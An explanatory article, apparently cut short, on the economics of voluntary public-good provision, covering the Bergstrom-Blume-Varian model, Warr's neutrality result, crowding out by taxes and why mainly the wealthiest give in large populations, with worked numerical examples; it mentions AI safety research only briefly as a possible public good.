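# Why voluntary funding of public goods falls to the richest, and whether AI safety research follows the pattern

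## How economists model voluntary giving to a public good

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. A sea wall, for example, protects every house behind it, including those whose owners gave nothing towards building it. Governments fund many public goods through taxes, but people and organisations also fund some voluntarily. Charities and much open-source software rely on voluntary contributions, and each member of a military alliance decides how much to spend on the common defence. AI safety research may also be a public good, since a published method for preventing an accident protects people who never funded it.

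Someone who gives voluntarily to a public good bears the whole cost of the gift, while everyone enjoys the result. Each person therefore has a reason to hold back and rely on the gifts of others, which economists call free riding. The modern theory of how much people give despite this, and who gives, dates from the 1980s. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved that redistributing income among people who already give does not change the total. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, then built the general model that most later work uses, including work showing that in a very large population mainly the wealthiest go on giving.

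### The model

Person i starts with wealth w_i, gives g_i to the public good and keeps the rest, x_i = w_i − g_i, for private consumption. A gift can be zero but not negative, because nobody may take out money that others have put in. The total supply G is the sum of all gifts, and one unit of money buys one unit of the public good no matter who gives it. Person i cares about x_i and G, but gets no satisfaction from being the one who gave. Economists call this pure altruism, although the term does not imply selflessness here.

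Everyone chooses a gift at the same time, taking the others' gifts as fixed. Person i's best response is the gift that suits them best given what the others give. A Nash equilibrium is a set of gifts in which each is a best response to the others, so nobody would want to change their own gift after seeing the rest. People in this model cannot bargain or make offers such as "I will give more if you do".

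The model also assumes that the private good and the public good are both normal. *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?* (Andreoni and Bergstrom 1996) uses the standard definition, that a person with more income chooses strictly more of each. Income here means what *Aggregative Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley 2003) defines as "full income", a person's wealth plus everyone else's gifts. Those gifts count because they are as useful to the person as money already spent on the public good on their behalf. If the others give 10 more, person i's full income rises by 10, and because both goods are normal, person i wants somewhat more of each. Person i can consume more of the private good only by giving less, but cuts their gift by less than 10 because they also want more of the public good, so total giving still rises.

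### Solving a simple case

Let everyone have the same preferences, with satisfaction given by

u = (1 − a) ln x + a ln G

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much people care about the public good. The logarithms mean that each further unit of either good matters less the more of it a person has. Moving one small unit of money from private consumption into a gift costs person i (1 − a)/x_i in satisfaction and brings a/G. A person who gives something stops at the point where these are equal, and this is an interior solution. A person for whom even the first unit costs more than it brings gives zero, and would take money out if the rules allowed it. That is a corner solution. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* fold both cases into one condition: private consumption is worth at least as much at the margin as the public good, with equality whenever the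 gift is positive.

For a contributor, the equality rearranges to x_i = (1 − a)G/a. Nothing on the right-hand side refers to person i. Every contributor therefore keeps the same amount of money, however much they started with, and this amount is also the threshold wealth that separates those who give from those who do not:

w* = (1 − a)G/a

Anyone with more than the threshold w* gives away the excess, w_i − w*, and everyone else gives nothing. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, derive such a threshold for any preferences that satisfy the general assumptions, provided everyone has the same preferences.

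That leaves G itself. If there are k contributors with joint wealth W_k, they keep k times w* between them and give the rest, so G = W_k − k(1 − a)G/a. Solving for G gives

G = aW_k / (a + k(1 − a))

Suppose Ana has 100, Ben has 80 and Cleo has 30. With a = 1/2, the formulas simplify to w* = G and G = W_k/(k + 1). If only Ana and Ben contribute, G = 180/3 = 60, so the threshold w* is also 60. Ana gives 40, Ben gives 20, and Cleo, who is below the threshold, gives nothing.

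No one can do better by changing their gift. When a = 1/2, people rank outcomes by the product of x and G, the form Cornes and Hartley use in their own numerical example. Ana's product is 60 × 60 = 3,600. Giving one more unit would lower it to 59 × 61 = 3,599, and giving one less would lower it to 61 × 59, the same amount. Cleo's product is 30 × 60 = 1,800, and giving one unit would lower it to 29 × 61 = 1,769.

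### Finding out who gives

The calculation above assumed that Ana and Ben were the contributors. In general, the problem is circular, because the formula for G requires the contributing set (everyone who gives something), and that set depends on G. Andreoni and McGuire (1993), in *Identifying the free riders*, describe the general procedure of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian as trial and error: guess a set, compute G, check whether everyone in the set wants to give and no one outside it does, and guess again if the check fails.

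When people share the same tastes, we can find who gives by starting with the richest person and working down. Ana alone would supply 50, which sets the threshold for giving at 50. Ben has 80, so he gives too, and the total and the threshold both rise to 60. Cleo has only 30, so she gives nothing and the search ends. If we counted her as a giver anyway, G would be 210/4 = 52.5 and her contribution would be negative, at −22.5.

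When tastes differ, wealth alone does not determine who gives. Someone of middling wealth who cares a great deal may give while a richer neighbour who cares less does not. Andreoni and McGuire therefore rank people by their free-riding level, which is how much others must supply before that person stops contributing. In the logarithmic case this is aw_i/(1 − a), which equals the person's wealth when a = 1/2. Ana would then stop giving if others supplied 100, Ben if they supplied 80 and Cleo if they supplied 30. A person contributes if and only if the equilibrium total is below their free-riding level.

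The next step is to go down the ranking and check whether each person, together with everyone ranked higher, has enough wealth to keep supply at that person's free-riding level. For Ben the level is 80. With G at 80, he and Ana would each want to keep 80, so they would need 240 in all (80 each, plus 80 for the public good). They have only 180, so supply cannot get that high, and Ben gives. For Cleo the level is 30, which would take 120 (30 for each of the three, plus 30 for the public good). They have 210, so supply will go past 30 and Cleo drops out, along with anyone ranked below her. This procedure identifies who gives without solving for an equilibrium.

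### Why there is only one equilibrium

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved that an equilibrium always exists and that there is only one. Cornes and Hartley show why by taking any total G and asking what each person would give if that total were the equilibrium. In the example, each person would give w_i − G, or zero if that is negative. If the total were 50, the gifts would be 50, 30 and 0, which add up to 80, more than the supposed total. If it were 70, the gifts would be 30, 10 and 0, which add up to only 40. At 60, the gifts add up to 60, so that is the equilibrium. Because the public good and the private good are both normal, a higher supposed total always goes with lower gifts, so the two can match only once.

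Richard Hirth and Clive Fraser each objected to the original proof of uniqueness, though not to the theorem. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1992) replied with a clearer proof in *Uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in private provision of public goods*, showing that both the total and the set of contributors are unique. Uniqueness matters because, if a group could settle at several totals, a transfer of money might move it from one to another and the theory would predict little. Normality rules this out. Ley (1996), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, draws a case with several equilibria, which arises when people want less of the public good as they grow richer.

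### Why the total is too small

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Everyone enjoys each unit of a public good at once, so the value of another unit is the sum of what it is worth to each person. Efficiency requires supplying more of the good until that sum falls to the cost of another unit.

In the example, Ana and Ben each value one more unit of the public good at exactly its cost, one unit of money, so they stop contributing there. Cleo values it at half that. The extra unit is worth 2.5 to the three together, but nobody buys it because the buyer would pay the full cost alone. In the two-person case in the University of Pisa's *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), the combined value is 2, and again nobody buys the extra unit.

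With these preferences, the efficient amount of the public good is the group's total wealth multiplied by a, which here is 105, compared with the 60 that voluntary giving produces. If all three cut their private consumption by 30 percent, Ana and Ben from 60 to 42 and Cleo from 30 to 21, they would free the missing 45, and each person's product of x and G would rise by 22.5 percent. But this arrangement would not last if giving were voluntary, because Ana would gain by giving one unit less while the others kept paying. Her product would rise from 42 × 105 = 4,410 to 43 × 104 = 4,472.

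### Neutrality

If voluntary giving supplies too little of a public good, a government too weak to tax people and build the good itself might still redistribute money to those most inclined to give. Economists before Warr assumed this would increase total giving, because people differ in how much of an extra dollar they contribute. On this view, moving a dollar from someone who would give 10 cents of it to someone who would give 40 cents should raise the total by 30 cents.

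Warr proved that redistributing wealth among contributors changes neither the total supply of the public good nor each person's private consumption, as long as they all keep contributing. This neutrality result holds even if people have different tastes.

The proof is short. What a contributor chooses to keep depends on that person's tastes and on G, and on nothing else; write it as x_i(G). Now add up the budgets of all the contributors:

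G = W_k − (the sum of x_i(G) over all contributors)

The equation depends on the contributors' wealth only through its sum, W_k. A transfer from one contributor to another leaves W_k unchanged, so the old G still solves the equation and, because the equilibrium is unique, remains the equilibrium. Since G is the same, so is each x_i(G). Each contributor's gift therefore changes by exactly the amount they gained or lost.

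Ana loses 10 to Ben, and Ben puts the whole 10 into the public good. Her own wealth falls by 10 and the gifts of others rise by 10, so her full income is unchanged. She therefore chooses the same combination of private consumption and public good as before, by giving 10 less.

| | Wealth before | Gift | Keeps | Wealth after | Gift | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 30 | 60 |
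| Ben | 80 | 20 | 60 | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Cleo | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 210 | 60 | 150 | 210 | 60 | 150 |

Taxing contributors to fund the public good doesn't raise the total either. If the government takes 10 each from Ana and Ben and spends the 20 on the public good, they cut their gifts to 30 and 10, and the total is still 60. Andreoni and Bergstrom credit this observation to Warr as well. The example is an extreme case of crowding out, in which government spending displaces private gifts unit for unit.

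The "Keeps" columns show that Ana, who began 20 richer than Ben, ends up no better off than he does. Faias and colleagues point out that contributors with the same tastes all reach the same private consumption and the same level of satisfaction, and that none of them cares which contributor receives any new money. If Ben receives an extra 30, G rises from 60 to 70 and he and Ana each keep 70. The result is the same if Ana receives it instead. Taken literally, this means that a billionaire who gives at all should live no more lavishly than the poorest person who gives. Rich donors plainly do not live that way, so either their tastes differ from other people's or the model leaves out something about why they give.

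Neutrality also depends on simplifying assumptions. Warr's argument covers a single public good and does not extend directly to people who support several at once, although it still holds if the state pays for the others. A given sum must buy the same amount of the public good whoever contributes it. Everyone must benefit from every gift. Allouch finds that neutrality has a limited scope in networks where people may benefit only from their direct neighbours' gifts. The model also assumes that people know one another's circumstances, and Barbieri and Malueg describe only this full-information case as well understood.

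Even where all of that holds, a transfer leaves the total unchanged only if it is small enough. Warr's condition, which Ley also illustrates, is that nobody may lose more than they were giving. Ana was giving 40, so up to 40 can pass from her to Ben. If all 40 does, she has 60 and gives nothing, he has 120 and gives 60, and the total is the same as before. Ben was giving 20, so up to 20 can pass from him to Ana. Ana can therefore hold anywhere from 60 to 120 of their combined 180 without changing the amount of the public good. Outside that range, one of them no longer gives and the total begins to change.

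## What happens when a transfer changes who gives

### The limit on a neutral transfer

Neutrality holds only while every contributor who loses money can cut their gift by the full loss. Someone who was giving 20 and loses 30 can cut the gift by only 20, so the remaining 10 has to come out of private consumption. That person offsets only part of the transfer, so total giving changes.

Ana began with 100 and gave 40, Ben began with 80 and gave 20, and Cleo began with 30 and gave nothing. If Ben transfers up to 20 to Ana, the total given stays at 60. (The calculations for these three and the other invented people below are illustrations, not results from the literature. They assume a = 1/2 unless stated otherwise, so k contributors with joint wealth W_k supply W_k/(k + 1).)

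Now suppose 30 passes from Ben to Ana, leaving him with 50 and her with 130. For the total to stay at 60, Ana would have to give 70 and Ben would have to take 10 out of the fund, which the rules forbid. Ben gives nothing instead, so the total rises. As it rises, Ana wants to keep more for herself, so she gives 65 rather than 70 and keeps the other 65. The total therefore rises by 5, half of the 10 by which the transfer exceeded Ben's earlier gift of 20.

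Even the smallest transfer to someone who gives nothing breaks neutrality. If Ana gives Cleo 10, Cleo is still far below the threshold for contributing and spends it all on herself. The contributors' joint wealth drops from 180 to 170, and total giving falls from 60 to 56.7. Ana cuts her gift from 40 to 33.3, and Ben makes up part of the difference by raising his from 20 to 23.3.

The total keeps falling by a third of each unit that Ana hands over, until Cleo has received 22.5. Cleo then has 52.5, which equals both the total and the threshold. She puts anything more she receives from Ana into the public good, so neutrality returns. Dividing the 210 equally, with 70 each, therefore also produces 52.5. If one person owned all 210, she would give half of it, or 105.

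### Which way the total moves

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended the theory to transfers large enough to change who contributes, and therefore how much of the public good is supplied. We can tell whether the supply rises or falls by adding up the gifts that people would want to make at the old total after the transfer. If these gifts come to more than the old total, the new equilibrium total must be higher. Cornes and Hartley add up gifts in the same way to prove that the equilibrium is unique.

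Suppose a redistribution raises the joint wealth of the current contributors by 10. At the old total supply, each of them would still want to keep the same amount as before, so together they would give at least 10 more. The increase would exceed 10 if one of them lost more than they had been giving, because their gift cannot fall below zero. The supply therefore rises however the contributors share the extra 10. In particular, moving money from a non-contributor to a contributor always raises it.

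How much the supply rises depends on how many people give. Cornes and Hartley consider the case where each contributor would spend half of any extra full income on the public good. With k contributors, an extra unit of their combined wealth then raises the supply by 1/(k + 1) of a unit. The rise is a half with one contributor, a third with two, an eleventh with ten and less than a hundredth with a hundred. Each contributor gives less when they see the total rise, and with many contributors these cuts cancel almost all of the increase.

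A transfer among contributors leaves their combined wealth unchanged. If total giving stayed at its old level, they would want to give exactly that much between them, or more if someone had lost more than they were giving. Such a transfer can therefore never reduce the supply, and can raise it only by making at least one person stop giving. Nobody new joins in, because a non-contributor whose wealth has not changed has even less reason to give when the total is higher, so the set of contributors shrinks, as it did when Ben lost 30.

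When everyone has the same tastes, redistribution that narrows gaps in wealth never raises the supply of the public good. *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2014) quotes this result from the fifth theorem of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (BBV). Under the same theorem, equalising wealth only among contributors, or only among non-contributors, leaves the supply unchanged.

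People with the same tastes share one threshold and give away whatever they have above it. Moving a unit between two people above the threshold lowers one gift by a unit and raises the other by the same amount. Moving a unit between two people below it changes neither person's gift. Moving a unit from someone above to someone below reduces the first person's gift but doesn't increase the second's until the recipient reaches the threshold. So a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one that narrows the gap between them cannot increase the gifts people want to make at the old total.

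Differing tastes can reverse the result. Suppose Dora has 100 and cares little about the public good (a = 1/4), while Emil has 60 and cares a great deal (a = 3/4). Emil gives 45 and keeps 15. With 45 already supplied, Dora would give only if she had more than 135, so she gives nothing. If 20 passes from Dora to Emil, each has 80, and Emil gives 60. Equalizing their wealth raises the supply by a third because the money goes to the person who wants to spend it on the public good.

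### More of the public good is not the same as more welfare

How well off people are depends on both the supply of the public good and what they keep for themselves. The last three columns of the table give each person's private consumption multiplied by the supply of the public good. When a = 1/2, a higher product means that the person is better off.

| Wealth of Ana, Ben, Cleo | Contributors | Public good | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
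|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 30 | Ana, Ben | 60 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| 120, 60, 30 | Ana | 60 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| 130, 50, 30 | Ana | 65 | 4,225 | 3,250 | 1,950 |
| 90, 80, 40 | Ana, Ben | 56.7 | 3,211 | 3,211 | 2,267 |
| 70, 70, 70 | All three | 52.5 | 2,756 | 2,756 | 2,756 |
| 210, 0, 0 | Ana | 105 | 11,025 | 0 | 0 |

Cleo is best off when there is the least of the public good, because the money she gains for herself outweighs the loss of 7.5 units of the public good. She also gains when Ben transfers 30 to Ana, although she neither gives nor receives anything, and only Ben loses.

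When Ana owns everything, she supplies 105, the efficient amount for this group. Any change would leave her worse off, so the outcome is Pareto efficient. But efficiency doesn't measure how the benefits are spread, and here Ben and Cleo have nothing to live on.

In *Improving Public Good Supply and Income Equality*, Buchholz and Rübbelke (2023) find that under certain preferences, a less equal distribution of income can raise voluntary supply of a public good above its level in the Lindahl equilibrium. That equilibrium is an efficient arrangement in which each person pays a personal price per unit that matches what the unit is worth to them. With the logarithmic preferences used here, voluntary supply can reach the Lindahl level but not exceed it.

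### Payments from non-contributors that benefit everyone

Cornes and Sandler (2000), in *Pareto-Improving Redistribution and Pure Public Goods*, showed that taking money from people who give nothing to a public good and handing it to a rich donor can make everyone better off, including the people who pay. Faias and colleagues explain the result with an example in which two non-contributors each hand a dollar to a single contributor. The contributor, now two dollars richer, gives more to the public good. If each of the other two values the increase at more than a dollar, all three are better off.

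This is easier with more people. Suppose one person has 100 and ten others have 20 each. The rich person gives 50, and the ten give nothing because each has less than the threshold of 50. Each of the ten has a product of 20 × 50 = 1,000. If each now pays 1 to the rich person, the rich person has 110 and gives 55. Each payer's product rises to 19 × 55 = 1,045, and the rich person's rises from 2,500 to 3,025.

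None of the ten would make this payment alone, because paying 1 would raise the public good only to 50.5 and lower the payer's product to 19 × 50.5 = 959.5. Each gains because the other nine also pay, so the scheme needs an enforceable agreement or a tax. The best payment is 5 each, which raises the public good to 75 and each payer's product to 1,125. If each pays 10, each payer's product returns to its starting level.

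Cornes and Sandler list the conditions that favour such gains, including many non-contributors who place a high value on more of the public good. In the example, the ten value a unit of the public good at 0.4 of a unit of money, and half of each payment goes into the public good. Each unit of money paid is therefore worth 0.2 to each of them, so if everyone pays the same small amount, they gain only if there are more than five payers.

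The result also depends on the number of contributors. With ten rich people instead of one, the payments would raise the public good only from 90.9 to 91.8, and each payer's product would fall from about 1,818 to 1,745. Paying rich donors benefits the payers only if the donors put enough of the money into the public good, and a large group of donors puts in very little of it.

### Whether inequality can raise total welfare

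The scheme above makes everyone better off. De Meza, Itaya and Myles (1997), in *In praise of inequality*, ask instead whether greater inequality can raise the welfare of society as a whole even though some people lose. They measure this with a social welfare function, a rule for combining everyone's satisfaction into one number. They show that when everyone has the same tastes, social welfare can rise if there is enough inequality that only the rich provide the public good.

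Ley gives a short proof for two people, which Ana and Ben can illustrate. When Ana has 120 and Ben has 60, Ben has just stopped giving and they are equally well off. Each has 60 for private consumption and enjoys 60 of the public good, so each values a little more private consumption as much as a little more of the public good. A transfer then moves one more unit from Ben to Ana.

Ana keeps half of the unit and puts the other half into the public good, so she gains a full unit's worth of satisfaction. Ben loses a unit of private consumption but gets back half a unit of the public good, so he loses about half as much as she gains. Since the two were equally well off, any smooth rule that treats people alike gives their gains and losses the same weight. Total welfare therefore rises, and Cleo's benefit from the public good increases it further.

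The same reasoning applies whenever Ana would spend part of an extra unit on the public good and keep the rest. Ley notes two exceptions. The transfer lowers welfare if people want private consumption and the public good only in fixed proportions, so that more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. It also does so if social welfare depends only on the worst-off person, who is now Ben in the two-person case. The transfer can raise welfare most when people care strongly about the public good and social welfare is the sum of their satisfaction.

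The combined satisfaction of Ana, Ben and Cleo is lower when each has 70 than when they have the original 100, 80 and 30. It is highest when one person has 140 and the other two have 35 each. The rich person then supplies 70 of the public good, compared with a total of 52.5 when wealth is equal.

The comparison assumes that the public good depends entirely on voluntary gifts. If a government instead kept everyone's income at 70, taxed each person 35 and spent the money on the public good, it would supply 105. Each person's product would be 35 × 105 = 3,675, and total satisfaction would be higher than under the best unequal division. The case for inequality therefore applies only when there is no better option than voluntary provision.

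Itaya, de Meza and Myles (2002), in *Income Distribution, Taxation, and the Private Provision of Public Goods*, similarly conclude that a government that can use only income taxes should create enough inequality that some people do not contribute. Commodity taxes may change this advice, depending on whether people "see through" the government's budget, meaning they connect the taxes they pay with the public good those taxes buy.

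### Taxes that pay for the public good

A government can also tax people and spend the revenue on the public good itself. How far this crowds out private gifts depends on whom it taxes, and the budgets show why. Suppose the government raises T in taxes, of which T_N comes from people who give nothing once the tax is in place. Each remaining contributor keeps x_i(G), as before, and gives whatever is left after tax. Adding the contributors' gifts to the government's spending gives

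G = W_k + T_N − (the sum of x_i(G) over all contributors)

where W_k is the contributors' joint wealth before tax. The taxes they pay have dropped out, because each unit reduces their gifts by one and increases government spending by one. Taxes on non-contributors remain in the equation, and they work exactly as if the government had handed the money to the contributors. In the earlier example of ten people paying 1 each, a tax that spent their 10 on the public good would also raise the supply to 55, since the rich person would cut their gift from 50 to 45.

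A tax of 6 on Cleo raises the supply from 60 to only 62, because Ana and Ben each cut their gifts by 2. This crowding out offsets two-thirds of the tax. Cleo is worse off because her product falls from 1,800 to 24 × 62 = 1,488. If the government instead taxes Ben 30, which is more than the 20 he was giving, he stops giving and the supply rises to 65, as it did when he handed 30 to Ana.

Most taxes fall on contributors and non-contributors alike. The next table shows what happens if the government taxes everyone's wealth at the same rate and spends all the revenue on the public good.

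| Tax rate | Tax revenue | Ana's gift | Ben's gift | Public good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 10% | 21 | 29 | 11 | 61 |
| 20% | 42 | 18 | 2 | 62 |
| 30% | 63 | 3.5 | 0 | 66.5 |
| 40% | 84 | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| 50% | 105 | 0 | 0 | 105 |

At a tax rate of 10 percent, the government spends 21 but the supply rises by only 1, because almost all the revenue comes from people who cut their gifts by as much as they are taxed. Ben stops giving at a tax rate of about 22 percent, and the supply then grows faster. After Ana stops too, at about 32 percent, no gifts are left to crowd out, and each further unit of tax adds a full unit to the public good. A small programme can therefore look useless even where a large one would raise the supply substantially.

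Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, found the same pattern when both governments and private donors help the poor. Donors cut their gifts by a dollar for every dollar the government transfers, until they are giving nothing. More government help leaves the recipients with more only after that point. Warr's alternative is to change what an extra dollar of giving costs the donor or brings in return, because donors have no reason to cancel out such a change.

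Full crowding out also requires contributors to recognize that their taxes fund the government's spending on the public good. Faias and colleagues point out that, when they do, a tax falling only on contributors has no effect, because they find it rational to offset the spending by cutting their own gifts. A donor who does not connect the tax with the spending does not have this reason to cut their gift one for one.

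### When people do not know each other's incomes

In all these examples, everyone knows how much money everyone else has. In Barbieri and Malueg's model, each person knows their own income but only the probabilities of the others' possible incomes. A strategy therefore sets how much a person gives at each income they might have. In equilibrium, each person's strategy is the best on average, given the others' strategies.

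To work this out, each person normally has to consider every combination of gifts the others might make. Barbieri and Malueg identify the preferences for which a person needs to forecast only the average of the others' gifts. For those preferences, and under conditions much like those of the original model, they prove that there is exactly one equilibrium.

When income is uncertain, the limit on neutrality applies to each possible income separately. Someone may give only if their income turns out high. A fixed tax on that person crowds out private giving by less than the amount of the tax, because at low incomes they have no gift to cut. A fixed tax on people who would give at every possible income still crowds out private giving one for one.

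A tax proportional to income also narrows the spread between a person's possible incomes. The effect on average giving depends on how gifts rise with income. If gifts rise more and more steeply, narrowing the spread lowers the average, because large gifts at high incomes had pulled it up. If gifts rise more and more slowly, narrowing the spread raises the average. If they rise in a straight line, the average stays the same.

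A proportional tax can therefore reduce private giving by more than it contributes, even though everyone keeps giving. The fixed part of the tax leaves total funding unchanged on average, but the tax also narrows the spread of incomes, which reduces the total. This could not happen if everyone had full information and the same people gave before and after the tax.

The effect is tiny in Barbieri and Malueg's numerical examples. Two people each have an income of 1, 1.5 or 2, with equal probability, and a proportional tax pays for a government contribution of 0.2. In the case with more than full crowding out, average supply per person falls from 0.501148 to 0.500998, or about 0.03 percent. Even replacing a guaranteed income of 1.5 with an even chance of 1 or 2 changes average gifts by less than half a percent. Neutrality is not exact here, but it is a very good approximation. Uncertainty about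 tastes may cause larger departures from neutrality. Barbieri and Malueg report that Gradstein, Nitzan and Slutsky (1994) gave examples in which neutrality easily fails when people do not know how much others are willing to pay.

### Several public goods and changing prices

A transfer between people who give to different causes can still be neutral if someone else gives to both. Faias and colleagues describe a result by Cornes and Itaya in which one person gives to cause A, a second gives to both A and B, and a third gives to B. If money passes from the first person to the third, the first gives less to A and the third gives more to B. The second person then shifts money from B to A, and both causes end up with what they had before.

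This works only while the second person's gift to B is large enough to make the shift. If they were giving B 5 and the transfer is 10, they cannot shift enough, and the connection breaks. The limit that stopped Ben from offsetting a loss of 30 now applies to a donor who took no part in the transfer. In *Does Equal Income Maximize Social Welfare*, Itaya, Mizushima and Myles (2025) find that when there are several public goods, ranges of the income distribution in which redistribution has no effect on welfare alternate with ranges in which it does.

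The basic model also has only one private good, so a transfer cannot change the relative prices of private goods. In practice, people buy different things. If money is transferred from a poor tenant who spends mostly on rent to a poor neighbour who spends mostly on food, the price of food may rise. Contributors who buy food then find that their money buys less, and they may change their gifts, although neither the tenant nor the neighbour gives anything. In the one-good model, a transfer between two non-contributors does not change the supply of the public good as long as both stay below the threshold.

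Villanacci and Zenginobuz analysed an economy with several private goods in a series of papers that Faias and colleagues survey. Redistributing money among contributors is still neutral there, within the usual limit. But moving money from non-contributors to contributors can either raise or lower the supply of the public good, whereas in the basic model it always raises it. A larger supply does not necessarily make everyone better off, and everyone can become better off without an increase.

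In most economies with these price effects, unlike in the basic model, the government can make everyone better off by taxing people and buying the inputs for the public good itself, because its purchases change prices. However, Villanacci and Zenginobuz assume that the public good becomes more expensive to produce as the supply grows. Faias and colleagues observe that nobody has separated the effect of this assumption from the effect of changing prices.

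Neutrality can also fail when contributors are large enough to move prices, as big countries can be when they fund international projects. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* reports that this can happen even if all the countries are identical, once they take into account how their contributions affect the prices of private goods.

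## Why mainly the wealthiest give in a large population

As a group grows, each contributor has more people to rely on. The supply of the public good rises, and so does the level of wealth above which people contribute, so people of middling wealth stop giving. In a very large population, usually only people near the top of the wealth distribution still give.

Andreoni and McGuire prove that newcomers can never reduce the total amount given. Suppose the total fell when they arrived. Everyone who gave before would still give, because the total would be even further below the level at which they stop. They would also keep less for themselves, because a contributor's private consumption rises and falls with the total. Each would therefore give more than before, so the total could not have fallen.

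The next table shows what happens to Ana (100), Ben (80) and Cleo (30) as identical copies of all three join the group. (As before, a = 1/2 unless stated otherwise, and the calculations for invented people and populations are illustrations.)

| Copies of each person | Each Ana gives | Each Ben gives | Each Cleo gives | Public good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 28 | 8 | 0 | 72 |
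| 3 | 22.9 | 2.9 | 0 | 77.1 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 99.0 |

Once there are four of each, the Anas together supply 80, which is as much as each Ben owns, so the Bens stop giving. With a hundred of each, the group is a hundred times richer than the original three but supplies only 1.65 times as much.

### Andreoni's theorem

Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that the fraction of people who contribute shrinks to zero as the population grows. Kotchen (2007), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods for Bads*, restates two related results, that the average gift also falls to zero and that total giving rises only to a finite level. All three results follow from the threshold wealth w*, which rises until it reaches the wealth of the richest person.

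The simplest case assumes that everyone has the same tastes, that nobody's wealth exceeds some maximum M, and that the distribution of wealth keeps its shape as the population grows. The derivation in the textbook section *Altruism, Free Riding, and Crowding Out of Private Charity* starts from the fact that each contributor gives away exactly what they have above the threshold:

G = the sum of (w_i − w*) over everyone with w_i > w*

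Dividing both sides by the number of people, n, gives the average gift:

G/n = the average excess over w*, counting everyone below w* as zero

The left-hand side shrinks toward zero as n grows because it divides G, which has a fixed ceiling, among more people. Nobody would give if the threshold w* passed M, so w* must stay below M. With logarithmic preferences, w* = (1 − a)G/a, so G must stay below aM/(1 − a).

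The right-hand side must therefore also shrink to zero. If the threshold levelled off below M, some fixed fraction of the population would always be above it, and their average excess would not disappear. So the threshold must rise to M. The people above it become a vanishing share of the population, and the total approaches aM/(1 − a).

This limit is the free-riding level of the richest person, the amount others would have to supply before that person stopped giving. It depends on how much the richest person has and how much people care about the public good, but not on how many people benefit. For example, if M = 100 and a = 1/2, voluntary gifts will never supply more than 100.

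The share of people who give falls to zero only if people become scarcer towards the top of the wealth distribution. When many people tie for richest, the size of each gift shrinks instead. In the table of copies, a third of the population are Anas, and they all keep giving however many there are. In Kotchen's more extreme example, 200 people each have 100 and a = 1/2. All 200 give, but only about 0.50 each, for a total of 99.5.

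Kotchen also points out that the finite limit depends on assuming that people always want to keep at least some minimum fraction of each extra unit of full income for private consumption. Without this assumption, some people might never want to keep more than, say, 60, however plentiful the public good becomes. Everyone like this with more than 60 would then always give, and the total would grow with the population.

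### A population with evenly spread wealth

Suppose wealth is spread evenly between 0 and 100. A fraction (100 − w*)/100 of the population is above the threshold, and these people give half of (100 − w*) on average. With a = 1/2 the threshold equals the total, so

G = n(100 − G)²/200

Writing s for the share of people who give, (100 − G)/100, turns this into ns² + 2s − 2 = 0, and the solution is

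s = (√(1 + 2n) − 1)/n

| Population | Public good | Share giving | Number giving | Average gift per person | Richest person's gift | Efficient supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | 36% | 4 | 6.4 | 36 | 250 |
| 100 | 87 | 13% | 13 | 0.87 | 13 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 4.4% | 44 | 0.096 | 4.4 | 25,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9 | 0.14% | 1,413 | 0.0001 | 0.14 | 25,000,000 |

The formula treats wealth as a smooth spread, but it works well even for small groups. If ten people have wealth of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, the richest four give a total of exactly 64.

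As the population grows from row to row, the share of people who give falls, but the number of givers rises to roughly 1.4 times the square root of the population. Faias and colleagues summarize the theorem as showing that only the richest consumer contributes when there are many potential contributors. That summary is too strong for this population, where 1,413 of a million people still give.

Those who give also give little. In the population of a million, the richest person gives 0.14 out of 100. People with 99 give nothing because the others already supply more than 99. The efficient supply grows in proportion to total wealth, while the actual supply barely changes. Voluntary giving therefore provides about a quarter of the efficient amount for ten people and less than a hundred-thousandth of it for a million.

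If people care less about the public good, both the total and the number of givers fall. With a = 0.01, only 142 of the million give, and together they supply about 1.01. A single person with 100 and the same tastes, acting alone, would supply 1.

A very small amount of government spending would end private giving in such a population. With a = 1/2, a tax of just over 0.0001 per head would raise more than 100, and nobody would then want to add to it. Taxes therefore mostly displace private gifts only at levels that are tiny relative to what a large population can afford.

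### When a few people are far richer than the rest

If wealth were spread evenly across a range, many people would be almost as rich as the richest. In reality, fewer people have fortunes close to the largest, and economists often describe wealth with a Pareto distribution. In this distribution, the number of people with at least a given amount of wealth falls by a factor of 2^t each time that amount doubles. The exponent t is called the tail index, and a lower index means that a few people hold more of the wealth. With t = 1.5, about a third as many people have at least 2 billion as have at least 1 billion.

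When t is above 1, people above any threshold w* exceed it by w*/(t − 1) on average. With t = 1.5, for example, people with more than 1 billion have an average of 3 billion, which is 2 billion above the threshold. If K people give, their gifts therefore come to about Kw*/(t − 1). The total must also equal aw*/(1 − a), from the formula for the threshold. Setting the two equal, w* cancels and leaves

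K = (t − 1)a/(1 − a)

This estimate does not depend on the size of the population. With t = 3 and a = 1/2, it gives two contributors whether the population is a thousand or a billion. With t = 1.5 and a = 0.1, it gives 0.06. Somebody always gives, so the true number is at least one, and an estimate this small means that the richest person usually gives alone.

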